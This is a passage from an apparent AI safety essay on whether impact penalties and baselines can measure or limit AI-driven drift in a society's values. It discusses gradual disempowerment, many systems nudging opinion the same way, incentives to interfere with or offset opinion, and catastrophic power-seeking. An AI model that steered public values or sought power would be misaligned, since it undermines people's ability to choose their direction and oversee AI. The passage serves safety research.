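The first term is how well the person could originally have achieved her goals $u_0$ without the AI. The second is how well her own behaviour is expected to achieve those same goals from time $t$ on. If the first is worth 10 points and the second 7, she has lost 3, even if she feels content. The paper acknowledges that this baseline stays fixed while a person's unaided skills decline through disuse. The paper also leaves out changes in the goals themselves, which would move the reference point, although such changes are the main case when judging collective values.

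Keeping the standard of year 0 forever would also mean treating every later moral insight as an error. Pettigrew, who proposed the before-and-after test for nudges, also suggests that people whose values change should base decisions on a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. For a society, that might mean combining the standards of year 0, year 10 and year 20. But someone would have to choose the weights, and the standards of year 20 will depend on what AI does until then.

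*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) acknowledges that we lack external reference points for judging how well many social systems serve people. It proposes tracking things that are easier to observe, such as the share of widely consumed content created primarily by humans rather than AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. These measures don't depend on whether people approve of the changes, but they track people's contact with AI rather than how far it has changed their values.

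The problem of influenced judges is real but easy to overstate. An AI may change someone's view of meat without changing her views on honesty and coercion, which she can use to criticise how it persuaded her. People who have seen advertisements all their lives can still recognise a misleading one. The problem would be far worse if AI had moved nearly everyone in the same direction on many questions, because people would have few other views to compare theirs with.

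### Would penalties stop a gradual drift?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that impact penalties would help with the kind of change they fear most. In their scenario, AI makes the world steadily faster and more complex. People rely on AI to understand what is going on, then to make decisions, and slowly lose the ability to choose where they are heading. This could take months or years without any single action standing out as having a large impact.

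These researchers also point out that people want AI to have large effects, such as helping countries negotiate agreements or improving institutions. It isn't clear in what sense the bad outcome has more impact than the good one. They accept that penalties could be useful if everyone had already agreed not to transform the world and worried only about doing so by accident, but they think this is unlikely.

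One reply, suggested in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, is that some critics fault impact measures for failing at something the measures were never meant to do. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner says that he mainly wants to stop very capable AI from seeking power in catastrophic ways. He thinks that preventing ordinary side effects is hopeless for a superhuman agent unless designers solve power-seeking first. He also concedes that his kind of measure misses some distant effects. If the agent causes a vase to break on the other side of the planet, its own options hardly change. The same is probably true when it changes the moral views of people it will never deal with again. This reply defends the research, but it also suggests that the research wasn't designed to protect collective values.

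The better reply is that a limit on every system would at least slow the change, which would give people more time to understand it and respond. Whether this works depends on how the effects combine. Suppose 1,000 AI systems may each shift opinion by 0.01 points a year:

$$\text{all in the same direction: } 1000 \times 0.01 = 10 \qquad\qquad \text{independent directions: about } \sqrt{1000} \times 0.01 \approx 0.3$$

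If the systems lean in unrelated directions, most of their effects cancel out, and opinion typically moves by about 0.3 points. If they all lean the same way, it moves by 10 points a year, even though every system stays within its limit. Defenders of impact measures hope for one that keeps the combined effect of interacting agents within the sum of their individual limits, but that sum is 10 points here, so such a measure would still allow the full shift.

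*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* cites growing evidence that current training methods produce models with similar outputs, and that these models make human language more like their own, so it is risky to assume that their influences will cancel out. However, similar wording doesn't prove that models share a moral slant.

The doubt therefore seems justified for penalties on individual systems. A limit on the combined effect of all systems could in principle catch a gradual drift, but to enforce it, regulators would have to estimate how values would have changed without AI. A system penalized for the total would also again have a reason to steer public opinion back to the baseline. The doubt is weaker when a baseline is used only to measure the drift, since a measurement can be useful without preventing anything.

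### Which lessons carry over

The table sorts the main lessons by whether they hold for a society's values.

| Lesson from research on single agents | Does it hold for a society? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The measured effect depends on the baseline | Holds fully | The same opinions can give 18, 8 or 0.8 points |
| "Doing nothing" needs a definition | Holds fully | AI that stops today differs from AI that never came |
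| Small effects can add up to a large one | Holds fully | Many systems may lean the same way |
| The starting-state baseline includes changes that the agent didn't cause | Holds as a measurement error | Values also change without AI |
| The stepwise baseline misses how earlier effects grow | Holds as a measurement error | People pass on views that AI gave them |
| The starting-state baseline encourages interference | Holds only under optimisation | Someone has to train, select or reward systems by the measure |
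| The inaction baseline encourages offsetting | Holds only under optimisation | An observer's estimate gives no system a reason to campaign |
| The stepwise baseline gives no reason to repair old effects | Holds only under optimisation | It matters when the measure decides what a company gains or loses |
| Less change is usually better, because people have arranged the world to suit themselves | Fails | AI may speed up a good change or slow a bad one |
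| Researchers can compute the baseline and try again | Fails | A society has no simulator and no restart |
| The people who judge the result stand outside the experiment | Fails | AI may have influenced their standards |
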